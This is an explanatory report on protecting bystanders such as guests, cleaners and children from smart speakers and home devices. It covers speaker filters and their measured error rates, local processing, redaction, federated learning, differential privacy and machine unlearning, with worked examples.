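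A recording light doesn't block any data and relies on bystanders to notice it. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of camera glasses, points out that lights fail when people are distracted, facing away or living with a sensory impairment. A cleaner washing up with her back to the smart speaker won't see its light, and a dinner guest will notice it only after the recording has begun.

Wearable devices can turn on their microphones more selectively. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes MeMic, which turns on its microphone only when a motion sensor detects the vibration of the wearer's own speech. It records nothing between the wearer's sentences, but it still picks up a bystander who talks at the same time. A smart speaker can't use this method because it isn't touching anyone.

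### Checking the wake word twice

Amazon runs its second check for the wake word on its servers, but a maker could run one inside the device. The device would hold the sound in memory for a moment longer and send it only if both checks detected the wake word. This would need a more capable chip, add a short delay, and make people repeat some genuine requests.

If the local check caught 90% of false wakes, the example household would send about 0.24 of them a month instead of 2.4. It would still send every deliberate recording, along with anything the cleaner or the friend said in the background. The check also can't help when Follow Up Mode lets people speak without a wake word.

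### How Amazon ended local processing

On-device processing analyses sound or images inside the device, so the raw recording need not go to the maker. Amazon offered a limited version, a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", until 28 March 2025. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reports that only the Echo Show 10, the Echo Show 15 and the fourth-generation Echo Dot had it. Customers also had to be in the United States and have the device set to English.

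Even those devices sent some audio to Amazon. *Alexa Removing "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" Feature* quotes Amazon's explanation that they did so for calls, messages and announcements, for teaching Alexa a person's voice, and for the security feature Alexa Guard.

Amazon told customers that it was ending the setting because Alexa's new generative AI features rely on processing in the cloud. It also said that fewer than 0.03% of customers used the setting. That figure is a poor guide to demand, because most customers had a different device, lived outside the United States or used another language, so they couldn't use it. The share among customers who had the choice would be more informative, though it would still leave out guests, who benefited from the setting without being Amazon's customers.

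Amazon moved the remaining users to "Don't save recordings", according to Android Authority's *Your Amazon Echo is losing the ability to process Alexa commands on-device* (2025). Under that setting, the audio goes to the cloud, and Amazon deletes it after processing the request but keeps the transcript. The setting also disables voice ID. The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025) treated this as the loss of a second privacy feature, because customers had to give up personalisation to stop Amazon saving their recordings. It attributed the changes to Amazon's push to introduce AI agents and make a profit from Alexa.

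Umar Iqbal, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, told the university that the underlying problem was a lack of transparency. He accepted that smart speakers lack the processing power to run large AI models, but said there were more private ways to use them and that Apple was more selective about what it sent to the cloud. Amazon's explanation is therefore reasonable for long conversations with Alexa+, but much weaker for simple commands, which the three Echo devices had been processing locally. Amazon could have kept processing those commands locally and asked before sending anything else.

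### What devices still process locally

According to Amazon, some Echo devices can dismiss a timer when they recognise a raised palm, without sending any images to the cloud. They can also start a routine when they detect snoring or coughing, without storing or sending the sound. These features show that a device can monitor a room continuously and keep the data at home, at least when it only has to recognise a few patterns.

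Local Voice Control delays sending recordings to Amazon but doesn't prevent it. The feature lets some Echo devices operate lights, plugs and switches when the internet connection fails, and the device sends the recording once the connection returns. If a cleaner was on the phone when the owner asked for the lights, that recording includes her voice.

Local processing protects bystanders only if the maker keeps their data out of training. A device could answer a request by itself and then upload the recording or the transcript later. It could also train a copy of the model at home and send the maker only the changes to the model, a method called federated learning. Those changes can still carry information about the recordings. To make a useful promise, the maker would state whether audio, transcripts, labels or model updates ever leave the device, and whether it trains on them.

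### How a speaker filter works

A speaker filter is software that keeps speech from enrolled people and discards or masks everyone else's. The owner enrols by reading a few sentences aloud. A neural network turns that recording into a vector (a list of numbers), which the device stores as the owner's voiceprint. Developers train the network to produce similar vectors for recordings of the same person, whatever the person says. ECAPA-TDNN, a network many researchers use, produces 192 numbers for each recording.

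When someone talks near the device, the software cuts the sound into short segments and turns each one into a vector. It then compares the new vector, *e*, with the enrolled vector, *c*, by calculating their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (*e* · *c*) / (|*e*| × |*c*|)

The software calculates the top of the fraction by multiplying each number in one vector by the matching number in the other and adding the products. The bottom is the length of one vector times the length of the other. A result of 1 means the vectors point in exactly the same direction, and a result near 0 means they have little in common.

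Suppose vectors had two numbers instead of 192 and the owner's voiceprint was (3, 4). A new segment at (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so it probably came from the owner. A segment at (4, −3) would score (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0, so it probably came from somebody else.

The filter keeps a segment if its score reaches a threshold. A false accept happens when the filter keeps a bystander's segment, and a false reject happens when it discards the owner's speech. Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false accept rate equals the false reject rate.

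A maker can set a stricter threshold to keep out more bystanders' speech. *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Srivastava, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for an always-listening assistant that should record only its owner. The filter judged sound in two-second windows, with a threshold chosen to aim for a false-accept rate of 1%. In a test using audio from YouTube videos rather than homes, it accepted 0.8% of other people's segments and lost about 12% of the owner's. The paper also reports that the filter correctly accepted 99.2% of the owner's segments, which is inconsistent with losing 12%, so it is unclear how much of the owner's speech would be lost. The filter needed only 0.08 seconds to process each second of sound on a Samsung phone, which suggests that a smart speaker with a similar chip could run one too.

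### A 5% error rate in one home and in a million

Suppose a smart speaker produces 300 segments a month, of which 60 contain only bystanders and 240 contain the owner. With an error rate of 5% each way, the filter makes these mistakes:

60 × 0.05 = 3 bystander segments pass

240 × 0.05 = 12 owner segments are lost

At three segments a month each, a million such homes would send the maker 3 million segments a month. The filter would remove another 57 million, so it would still be far better than no filter.

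The calculation also leaves out segments in which a bystander talks in the background while the owner is speaking. If 12 of the owner's 240 segments included a bystander and the filter accepted 95% of them, about 11 would pass. That is almost four times the number of bystander-only segments that pass, even though the filter would have correctly recognised the owner in each one.

### Short remarks and overlapping voices

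Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026), in *OpenSVBench*, cite a system with an equal error rate of only 0.14% on VoxCeleb, a standard test that uses speech from online videos. When they tested 18 publicly available systems in 11 kinds of conditions, including distant microphones, noise and unfamiliar accents, the best system had an average error rate of 9.96%.

Short remarks are hard to match to a speaker because they contain little information about the voice. Across the 18 systems, the average error rate on VoxCeleb was 31.2% for half a second of speech and 4.7% for three seconds. On CN-Celeb, a Chinese collection, it fell only from 36.1% to 15.6%. *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) reports a method that cut the error rate on one-second clips by more than half, to about 8.3%. A maker could also discard any speech too short to judge reliably, but would then lose many of the owner's commands, such as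 "stop" and "next song".

Overlapping speech is even harder, because one vector has to describe two voices. When Shangguan and colleagues ran tests on CHiME-6, a collection of dinner-party recordings, the average error rate rose from 14.8% with light overlap to 30.0% with heavy overlap.

Target-speaker extraction uses a sample of the owner's voice to try to separate the owner's words from other voices, instead of accepting or rejecting a whole audio segment. Its worst error is extracting the wrong person's voice, which can produce a clear recording of a bystander labelled as the owner.

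Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker-Consistent Grounding for Confusion-Resilient LLM-Based Target Speech Extraction*, extracted the wrong person's voice less often by producing five versions of the extracted speech and keeping the one most similar to the owner's sample. The error rate fell from 6.87% to 0.75% in clean mixtures of two voices, and from 18.95% to 10.46% in noisy ones. Some newer extraction systems generate the speech afresh, which makes it sound better but can add words that nobody said. A maker that trained on this output could teach its model invented speech.

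*Multimodal Target Speaker Extraction* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current methods reduce confusion between speakers but can't guarantee that software will separate very similar voices that are new to it.

### Relatives, children and ageing voiceprints

Families are a difficult case for speaker filters because relatives often sound alike. In *Kinship Verification Using Voice* (Mishra and Kinnunen, 2026), the best system had an equal error rate of 5.26% when distinguishing people from strangers and 9.83% when distinguishing them from relatives. Relatives of the same gender, such as two sisters, were the easiest to confuse. Only 3.4% of the comparisons between different people involved relatives, so the overall rate was 5.41%, close to the rate for strangers. Relatives would make up a much larger share of the comparisons in a family kitchen.

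Systems trained on adults are worse at telling young children apart by voice. Zheng, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification*, measured an error rate of about 31% for children from kindergarten to second grade, compared with 0.80% for adults. Further training on children's speech lowered the children's error rate to between 8.6% and 10.1%.

These results apply to a filter that has enrolled the seven-year-old and has to reject a classmate. Rejecting children is easier for a filter that has enrolled only the adult owner, because young children's vectors are usually far from adults'. Zheng and colleagues built a separate classifier that correctly labelled 99.6% of children's recordings and 95.0% of adults'. However, the children were reading scripts, and a child shouting for a song over a running tap would be harder to classify.

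*Speaker Verification Under Real Classroom Conditions for English Speech* (Tabatabaee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in noisier surroundings, using recordings of teachers and pupils in 18 mathematics classrooms from sixth to eighth grade. A standard system had an error rate of 20.26%, and one adapted to classrooms had 15.40%. Errors increased when pupils talked in groups. Results from group talk may be a better guide to how a system would perform at a busy dinner than a test with one person reading aloud.

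Voices also change after enrolment. In *From Voiceprints to User Entities*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a voice filter on repeated recordings of 373 people, with the threshold set to accept about 2% of impostors. The filter rejected 29.8% of genuine recordings made within a day of enrolment and 55.6% of those made after about a year. A stronger network made fewer mistakes, but its rejection rate still rose from 5.19% to 12.96% over the time gaps they tested.

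This ageing affects the owner, not bystanders, since the share of impostors that the filter accepted fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.4%. But bystanders lose protection if the maker responds by lowering the threshold. Automatic updates to the voiceprint also create a risk, because a filter that accepts a guest by mistake may add the guest's voice to the owner's voiceprint and then accept the guest more easily next time. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring a closer match to update a voiceprint than to accept a segment.

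Children's voiceprints need replacing sooner than adults' because children's voices change as they grow. *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification* (Shetty, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces training methods that cut errors by 19.4% when recordings were a year apart, but by only 6.1% when they were three years apart.

### The example home with measured error rates

The next table repeats the calculation for 60 bystander segments and 240 owner segments. If a study reports only an equal error rate, the table uses that rate for both kinds of mistake.

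| Measured in | False accepts | False rejects | Bystander segments that pass | Owner segments lost | Bystander segments from a million homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube audio, strict threshold (Srivastava and colleagues) | 0.8% | 12% | 0.5 | 29 | 480,000 |
| Repeated recordings, within a day (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.0% | 29.8% | 1.2 | 72 | 1.2 million |
| Repeated recordings, after a year (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.4% | 55.6% | 0.8 | 133 | 840,000 |
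| Unrelated people (Mishra and Kinnunen) | 5.26% | 5.26% | 3.2 | 13 | 3.2 million |
| Relatives (Mishra and Kinnunen) | 9.83% | 9.83% | 5.9 | 24 | 5.9 million |
| Classrooms, adapted system (Tabatabaee and colleagues) | 15.40% | 15.40% | 9.2 | 37 | 9.2 million |
| Half-second clips (Shangguan and colleagues) | 31.2% | 31.2% | 19 | 75 | 19 million |

The original figure of 5% is realistic for unrelated adults who speak for a few seconds, but too optimistic for relatives, noisy rooms and brief remarks. None of these studies measured a filter in a kitchen, so a maker would need to run its own tests before choosing a row.

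The results favour a strict threshold. Even the filter that lost 133 of the owner's 240 segments would leave 107 a month, or 107 million from a million homes. A large maker would therefore still have enough data if it discarded most of what owners say to keep more bystanders out.

A strict filter is more likely to discard the owner's speech when the owner has a cold, speaks briefly or talks over an extractor fan. Those recordings are some of the most useful for training, so the maker would have to replace them with recordings from paid volunteers.

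### Enrolling only the owner

A filter can work with only the owner's voiceprint stored. When a guest speaks, the software compares the guest's voice with the owner's, finds no match, and deletes both the audio segment and the voiceprint computed from it. The maker then stores no voiceprints of guests, although biometric laws may still cover the temporary ones. The filter also works on a guest's first visit, whereas a list of voices to exclude would miss anyone new.

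If the filter also controls whom the device answers, bystanders such as the owner's partner or seven-year-old can't ask it for a recipe or a song. A maker can avoid this by letting the device answer everyone and using the filter only to select recordings for training.

Filtering out a child's voice before data leaves the home works best when the device can answer the child's request by itself and then delete it. If the answer comes from the cloud, the child's voice has to leave the home. The filter can then only label the recording as unsuitable for training, and the family has to trust the device's maker to respect the label.

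The partner could choose to enrol, but each added voiceprint makes it more likely that a guest will match one. If a guest has a 1% chance of matching any one voiceprint, and the chances are independent, the chance of matching at least one of four is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets* (2021) also found that error rates rose as more members of a household enrolled. A maker that lets a whole family enrol should raise the match threshold as more members do so.

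### Redacting speech and blurring faces

Redaction removes sensitive words from a recording or transcript and keeps the rest. *Safeguarding Privacy in Edge Speech Understanding with Tiny Foundation Models* (2025) describes a small on-device model that estimates when sensitive words occur and masks those moments before the device sends the audio to the cloud. The device then combines the cloud's transcript with its own. The system needs a sixteenth of the memory of earlier tools of this kind, so it suits cheap devices.

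Names and card numbers are easier to redact than topics. Software might remove "antidepressants" from a friend's remark but miss "the pills my doctor gave me after the divorce". Redaction also leaves the friend's voice in the recording unless the maker keeps only text. Redaction is most useful as a backup for when a speaker filter accepts a bystander's speech by mistake.

A device can blur people in video before storing or sending it. *BLINDSPOT* (2025) describes a system in which bystanders signal whether they want a camera to blur their faces. They can do this without any equipment, with a cheap light emitter, or with a more expensive radio tag. The system has to guard against one person changing another's choice, which can happen by accident when people stand close together. *Mind the Gap* adds that a device can ignore such signals unless a mandatory standard requires it to respond.

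Blurring everyone by default would be better for the cleaner, who shouldn't have to wave at a camera in each of the eight homes she cleans. Even with her face blurred, someone who knows when she comes may be able to identify her by her build, clothes and walk. Blurring also doesn't hide her voice, so a camera with a microphone needs to filter out bystanders' voices too.

A household robot has to see people clearly to avoid bumping into them. It could use the original video on board and blur only the copy it sends to the developer. Blurring would do little harm to training if the robot is learning to fold towels, since the useful part of the picture is usually the hands and the towel.

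### Sensors that leave speech out

Some devices don't need speech. A monitor that checks whether an older person is cooking and washing as usual can work from the sounds of pans and water. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (Nicolaou and Efstratiou, 2026) describes an earlier project that used microphones in three care homes for a year. Residents and carers were reluctant to consent because the system might capture their conversations. The project team therefore set the system to stop recording whenever software detected speech, but a background radio could keep recording off for long periods.

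Nicolaou and Efstratiou trained a model to suppress speech and keep other sounds. They mixed public recordings of speech with household and environmental noises, so they didn't have to record anyone's conversations for training. In tests with speech louder than the background, the transcription program Whisper recovered 89.0% of the words before filtering and 5.2% after, when about 2.2% would be expected by chance. Removing speech also made activities easier to recognise in those tests, because speech had been drowning out the useful sounds.

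The filter removed speech less completely from real home recordings. A speech detector found speech in 8.5% of the audio before filtering and 2.7% afterwards. The filter also deliberately keeps the sounds of people's routines, so the filtered audio could still reveal when the cleaner arrives and how long she spends on the dishes.

Other designs avoid recording ordinary speech. PrivacyMic, which Nicolaou and Efstratiou review, recognises activities from sounds too high or too low for people to hear. SAMoSA combines a smartwatch's motion data with audio sampled at 1 kHz or less, which makes speech hard to understand. These designs are good choices for fall detectors and activity monitors, and they give manufacturers little reason to record conversations. They can't replace the microphone in a device that must understand spoken requests.

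### How to test a maker's claim

The owner of a smart speaker can test whether it sends bystanders' speech to its maker. With a friend's agreement, the owner asks the speaker for a timer while the friend reads an unusual sentence in the background, then plays the recording in the account's history. If the sentence is audible, the device has sent the friend's speech to the maker. If the history contains nothing, the test is inconclusive, because the maker decides what the history shows.

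A regulator or researcher can also measure how much data the device sends, since encryption hides the contents of the traffic but not its size or timing. The tester could play an hour of conversation without a wake word and compare the traffic with a silent hour's. The test should run for several days, and the tester should disconnect and reconnect the internet during it, because a feature such as Local Voice Control may upload recordings later.

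To test the filter itself, an outsider needs its output. Nicolaou and Efstratiou offer a good model because they checked whether software could still detect speech, transcribe the words and identify the person, but their attackers used ordinary speech software. They cite an earlier project, Kirigami, which showed that attackers could recover more speech by training their software on the processed audio. A tester should try this too, since a maker's own engineers could do it.

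Makers can submit their speaker filters' scores to the public leaderboard that Shangguan and colleagues run, which compares every system on the same 9.15 million pairs of recordings. Makers should also test their devices in real kitchens and report false accepts separately for relatives, children, strangers, short remarks and overlapping speech, because a single average can hide a high error rate for the people most likely to be in the room.

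If a filter accepts none of 300 bystander segments in a test, the tester can be 95% confident only that its false-accept rate is below about 1%. If a million homes each record 60 bystander segments a month, a 1% rate would let through 600,000 segments a month. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 segments with none accepted, and they should come from many people, because a filter that always rejects one friend may accept another.

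Some makers may claim instead that their AI model ignores bystanders. Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs*, tested this with recordings of a main speaker and a bystander, some representing shared living areas. They told each model to listen only to the main speaker, then asked questions about both people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) correctly answered "I don't know" to 59.2% of the questions about the bystander. Special training raised a smaller model's score from 31.5% to 96.1%.

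A high score on this test shows that a model won't readily repeat what a bystander said, but not that the recording stayed at home. The model receives all the audio before it declines to answer, so the maker could still store that audio and train the next model on it.

Tests of a device can't reveal what happens on the maker's servers, so a regulator would also have to trace a known recording through the maker's training records. It should repeat the tests after major software updates, because what a device sends to the cloud can change even when its hardware doesn't. This happened to three Echo models when Amazon withdrew local processing.

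## Limiting what a model learns, and removing it later

Even a strict speaker filter could let through about 480,000 segments of bystanders' speech a month from a million homes. If the maker trains on them, the model may later leak information about the people recorded. Some of those people would also object to the maker using their words even if nothing leaked. Most available techniques reduce the risk of a leak but do little to address that objection.

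### What models retain from training

Each training recording slightly changes a model's parameters. The model usually retains a general improvement, such as a better ability to understand children, rather than the recording itself. But it can also memorise a specific detail that someone can later extract or detect.

Liu (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested this at Meta using invented people. Liu further trained an existing model on 1,000 spoken questions about private facts, such as phone numbers and salaries, and 1,000 about harmless ones, such as hobbies. Liu then asked the private questions again in synthetic voices that weren't in the training data. The model revealed the right answer to 1.3% of them after five passes through the data, 19.5% after 20 and 49.4% after 40.

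That is a harsh test, because Liu trained the model to give those answers. The friend's remark about antidepressants would more likely be in the background of a recording used to teach the model about timers. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied the equivalent problem in text. They fine-tuned models on German hospital reports to write follow-up plans, a task in which patients' names are irrelevant. They then gave each model the text leading up to a name, plus the name's first letter, and let it continue. One small model completed 91 names correctly, compared with 25 before fine-tuning, although both totals covered only 15 different names. In a larger model, the number of correct completions fell from 83 to 48. Fine-tuning doesn't always make such leaks worse, and some correct answers are probably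 guesses at common names.

It is hard to predict which details a model will memorise. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) says that rare phrases, repeated examples and larger models increase the risk, but Szep and colleagues found that repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in how often names appeared in model output. A remark recorded only once may still be memorised. *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024) found signs that a speech recogniser had memorised artificial phrases that appeared once in its training data. When the researchers limited how much groups of examples could change the model, they found these signs only for phrases that appeared at least four times.

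Cameras raise the same problem. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to name invented people in photographs that also happened to show a number. After 100 passes through the training data, a statistical test could distinguish a person's own number from someone else's about 70% of the time, yet the researchers almost never got the model to state the number. A robot that learns to fold towels beside an open letter could similarly retain traces of the letter.

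Models that generate speech may be riskier than models that transcribe it. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three voice generators and tested whether an outsider could tell whose voices had been used to train them. The test scored between 0.80 and almost 1, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The outsider would need only other recordings of the person. A maker that used kitchen recordings to give its assistant a more natural voice would need to account for this risk.

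Some evidence is reassuring. In one attack on speech models, researchers replace a name in a recording with noise or silence and check whether the model fills it in. *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models* (2024) reports that replacing names with silence recovered the right name from 2.7% of the recordings used in a model's initial training, compared with 11.8% in earlier work on a different kind of training. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that Google found no personal information in the memorised text its Gemma 3 models produced, but Google relied on detection software, which may not flag a remark about someone's health that contains no name or number.

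An assistant can also leak words it never learned in training. In *When Helpful Context Leaks*, Züfle and Niehues (2026) gave speech models background notes containing a word that sounded like one in the recording. The models sometimes wrote the word from the notes, such as "Nexus", the name of a confidential project, when the speaker had said "Texas". Fine-tuning without such notes caused almost no leakage. A maker that keeps household notes to help its assistant should test those notes for leaks separately from its training data.

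### Whether a bystander could prove that a model used a recording

A membership test is meant to determine whether a model was trained on a particular recording. *AudioTrace* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,285 YouTube recordings, fine-tuned three audio models on 640 of them and held out the other 645. Its test had each model write and answer questions about a recording, then measured the model's confidence in its answers. The best score was 0.60, only a little better than guessing.

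Suppose someone runs the test on 1,000 recordings that a model trained on and 1,000 that it didn't. If the test is set so that it wrongly flags 50 of the unused recordings, it would correctly flag only about 100 of the used ones. About a third of the flagged recordings would be false positives, and the test would miss about 900 of the used ones.

The score rose to about 0.82 when Sun and colleagues gave the test the original training questions and answers. A dinner guest doesn't have that material, and probably doesn't even have a copy of the recording, so the maker can investigate its own model far better. Regulators should therefore ask for training records instead of expecting bystanders to prove from the outside that a recording was used.

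Some published membership tests look more powerful than they are. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) report a score of 0.94 on a popular collection of audiobook recordings. But a simple program that never consulted the model scored almost 1, because the recordings set aside for testing sounded different from those used for training. On two collections without that flaw, the membership tests scored between 0.49 and 0.52. On a collection of parliamentary speeches, they scored up to 0.68, but this fell to about 0.5 when the researchers replaced the speakers' voices with synthetic ones. The researchers concluded that the models had memorised links between a voice and its words, though this is tentative because the parliamentary collection also had some of the flaw.

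### Using a remark without leaking it

If the friend's only fear is that colleagues will learn about the antidepressants, a model that can't reveal the remark removes much of the problem, provided that the maker also protects or deletes the recording. But the cleaner may object that a company used her call with her doctor to build a product without asking or paying her, and proof that the model leaks nothing doesn't address that objection.

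To respect the cleaner's objection, the maker has to leave the call out of training, even if nobody could detect its effect on the model. The maker wants these recordings because millions of them together improve the model. If it may use each one because its individual effect is undetectable, it may use them all, and her refusal never counts.

### Training on the device

Federated learning lets a maker train a model without collecting the recordings:

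1. The maker's server sends the current model to a group of speakers.
2. Each speaker trains its own copy on recordings stored in the home.
3. The speaker sends back an update, which lists how far each parameter moved.
4. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model and starts again.

Suppose one parameter is 0.50 and three speakers send changes of +0.04, −0.01 and +0.03. The average is +0.02, so the new value is 0.52. A real model has millions or billions of parameters, and the server combines updates from many more homes.

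Model updates can reveal a lot about the recordings used to produce them. In *Privacy attacks for automatic speech recognition acoustic models* (2021), Tomashenko, Mdhaffar and colleagues identified speakers from models adapted to their voices, with an equal error rate of 1–2%. *SPEAR* (2024) describes an attack that exactly reconstructed batches of up to about 25 images from an update, in around a minute per batch. The attack works on a simple type of network, and the result may not carry over to kitchen recordings. *SPEAR++* (2025) extends the method to overcome some of its limits on scale.

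The maker can reduce this risk with secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to ensure that the server can recover only the sum of many updates. It can also add random noise. Both measures are worthwhile. Federated learning also avoids creating a central store of recordings that employees could listen to.

None of this settles the question of consent. The smart speaker in the kitchen still trains on the friend's remark, and the maker still benefits from it. An owner who hears that "your recordings never leave your home" may reasonably think that the maker doesn't use them. Deletion also becomes harder to trace, because the device may erase the recording while its effect remains in a shared model that combines updates from thousands of homes.

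### Changing the voice and keeping the words

Voice anonymisation makes it harder to recognise the person speaking. In a common version, one program transcribes the recording and another reads the transcript in a different voice. If models do memorise links between voices and words, this should weaken those links.

A person's words can still identify them after their voice is disguised. *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio* (Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on telephone conversations, comparing calls by the same person on different topics with calls by different people on the same topic so that the topic wouldn't reveal the speaker. Disguising the voice defeated software that compared voices. Software that compared vocabulary and phrasing could still match speakers, and it improved as it received more of their speech. A partner who talks to a kitchen speaker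 all day supplies far more speech than a guest who says one sentence.

Aggazzotti and colleagues then had language models paraphrase the transcripts, which reduced the accuracy of the matching to about chance. A model small enough to run locally did nearly as well as GPT-5. However, paraphrasing hides a speaker's style much better than it hides facts. A paraphrase of the friend's remark would still mention antidepressants, and anyone who knew who came to dinner could work out who said it.

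Accents are harder to handle. *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2026) found that some systems leave enough of an accent to help re-identify the speaker. One system reduced accent-identification accuracy by 68% on average. But accents are one of the main reasons for a maker to collect these recordings. Synthetic speech in a clear, standard voice does little to teach a model how the cleaner sounds over a running tap.

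Tests of anonymisation can also mislead. Many use recordings of volunteers reading books aloud, and *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) shows that the text of a book can help identify the person reading it even after their voice has been altered. A maker should test its system on household conversation.

### Differential privacy and the cleaner's eight homes

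Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data can change a trained model. The unit might be one recording, one device or one account. Call the training method *M*, and take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one of them lacks a single unit. For every set of possible results *S*, the method must satisfy:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

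The left side is the probability of getting a result in *S* with the unit included. The right side limits how far that probability can exceed the probability without the unit. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the main limit fails. Developers usually provide this protection during training by capping each unit's influence and adding random noise to the updates.

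If δ is zero, studying the model can raise someone's estimated odds that a unit was in the training data by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 2.7 when ε is 1. If each smart speaker counts as one unit, this limit covers everything the device recorded, including the voices of the owner, partner, child and guests. This suits a friend who visits only one home with a smart speaker, since they benefit without needing an account.

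It suits the cleaner badly. She appears on eight speakers, so removing her from the data could change eight units, and the limits multiply:

e¹ × e¹ × … (eight times) = e⁸ ≈ 2,981

Her guarantee is therefore an ε of 8, although the maker can truthfully advertise an ε of 1 per device. The table shows the maximum amount an observer's suspicion could rise after studying the model.

| Observer's initial suspicion that the data includes her | Highest possible suspicion with ε = 1 | Highest possible suspicion with ε = 8 |
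|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 96.8% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and a real attack might achieve much less. But the guarantee is the reason to use differential privacy, and it gives the cleaner almost no protection. If each home also had a camera that counted as a separate unit, her ε would be 16. Publishing new models weakens the guarantee further, because under the simplest accounting rule the ε values add up. Even without the added cameras, twelve monthly models, each with an ε of 1 per device, would give a device a total ε of 12 and the cleaner 96.

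The maker could instead use the person as the unit of privacy, but it would need a voiceprint to know which recordings are the cleaner's, and that voiceprint could reveal where she works. A better solution is to assume a maximum, such as 20 devices per person, and set ε to 0.05 per device. Anyone who appears on 20 devices or fewer would then have an ε of at most 1, and the maker wouldn't have to identify anybody. This requires much more noise, which makes the model less accurate unless the maker has data from a very large number of homes.

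A unit of one recording would protect bystanders even less. At an ε of 1 per recording, a partner who appeared in 100 recordings would have an ε of 100. Assessing a maker's claim requires knowing what the unit is, how many units one bystander could affect and how many models the figure covers.

Differential privacy can help in practice even when its formal guarantee is loose. Szep and colleagues used an ε between 2 and 8 for each document, and in one task it reduced a measure of leaked names by more than 60%, the largest reduction of any method they tried. But training became unstable, and the models sometimes repeated themselves. *Sotto Voce* (2022) combines differential privacy with federated speech recognition, so that organisations can contribute to a shared model without handing over their recordings. If the server adds the noise, it can still inspect the original updates, so adding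 noise on each device protects people better from the maker.

### Deleting recordings for someone with no account

Under European law, the friend and the cleaner can ask the maker to delete recordings of them even if they have no account. The maker can often find the recordings from the place and time of a visit. The cleaner could give her regular hours at each address, but that would reveal her working week to the company.

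The maker could make it easier to keep recordings out of training by treating those requests differently from requests to delete recordings. If anyone could delete the owner's history, an abusive partner could destroy evidence. Leaving recordings out of training doesn't harm the owner, so the maker can accept those requests with little proof of identity. A smart speaker could have a button or spoken command that lets anyone in the room keep the past few hours out of training.

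The friend's remark may survive after the audio is deleted, in a transcript, a reviewer's label, a voiceprint, a test set, or copies to which engineers have added noise. Amazon deletes recordings and transcripts when an owner asks, but it keeps a copy of the transcript if someone reported a problem with the recorded request. It also says that deletion may not remove copies that it has de-identified and no longer links to an account. De-identification hides the friend's identity from a casual reader, but it also prevents Amazon from finding the remark when the friend wants it deleted.

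A maker can prepare for deletions by giving every recording an internal number and attaching that number to each transcript, label and copy made from it. The maker's records of how each model was trained should use the same numbers, so that it can tell whether a deleted recording affected a model still in use.

### Retraining a model or making it forget

The most reliable way to remove a recording's influence is to retrain the model without it. Developers can reduce the computation this takes by dividing the data into groups, training a separate part of the system on each, and retraining only the parts that a deletion affects. This works well for a friend recorded by only one speaker. But if a maker assigned speakers at random to 20 groups, the eight that recorded the cleaner would fall into about seven groups on average, and removing her would require retraining about a third of the system.

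Unlearning is an attempt to change the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. Liu compared several methods. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step, making the private answers less likely. In task arithmetic, developers train a separate copy of the original model on the private facts alone, measure how its parameters change, and subtract a fraction of that change from the model in use. Other methods train the model to refuse private questions.

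Gradient ascent gave the best balance. The table shows its results for the model that had made 40 passes through the data.

| Model | Private facts revealed | Harmless facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.4% | 65.3% |
| After 15 passes of gradient ascent | 9.7% | 62.1% |
| After 25 passes of gradient ascent | 1.0% | 37.0% |
| Retrained without the private facts | 0.7% | 70.4% |

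Unlearning removed about 80% of the leakage with few side effects, but removing nearly all of it also removed many harmless facts about the same people. Retraining was better at both removing leakage and keeping harmless facts. Liu needed to know exactly which facts to remove, and a maker that can't find the friend's remark can't use any of these methods.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han et al., 2026) describes an attempt to remove people instead of facts. The researchers trained a speech recogniser on 100 speakers, then used a new method to break up the patterns that distinguished five of them. A membership test on those five scored 60.1% before unlearning and 52.6% afterwards, almost the same as the 52.7% for a model retrained without them. The recogniser could still transcribe their speech, getting 9.6% of their words wrong compared with 8.9% before.

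After gradient ascent, an older method, the recogniser got 99.6% of the five speakers' words wrong, and it did almost as badly after SCRUB, another older method. If a maker used either one to meet the cleaner's request for privacy, she could be left unable to operate a smart speaker. The new method still needs enough recordings of each person to identify what to remove, and Ok and colleagues tested it on clear, scripted speech.

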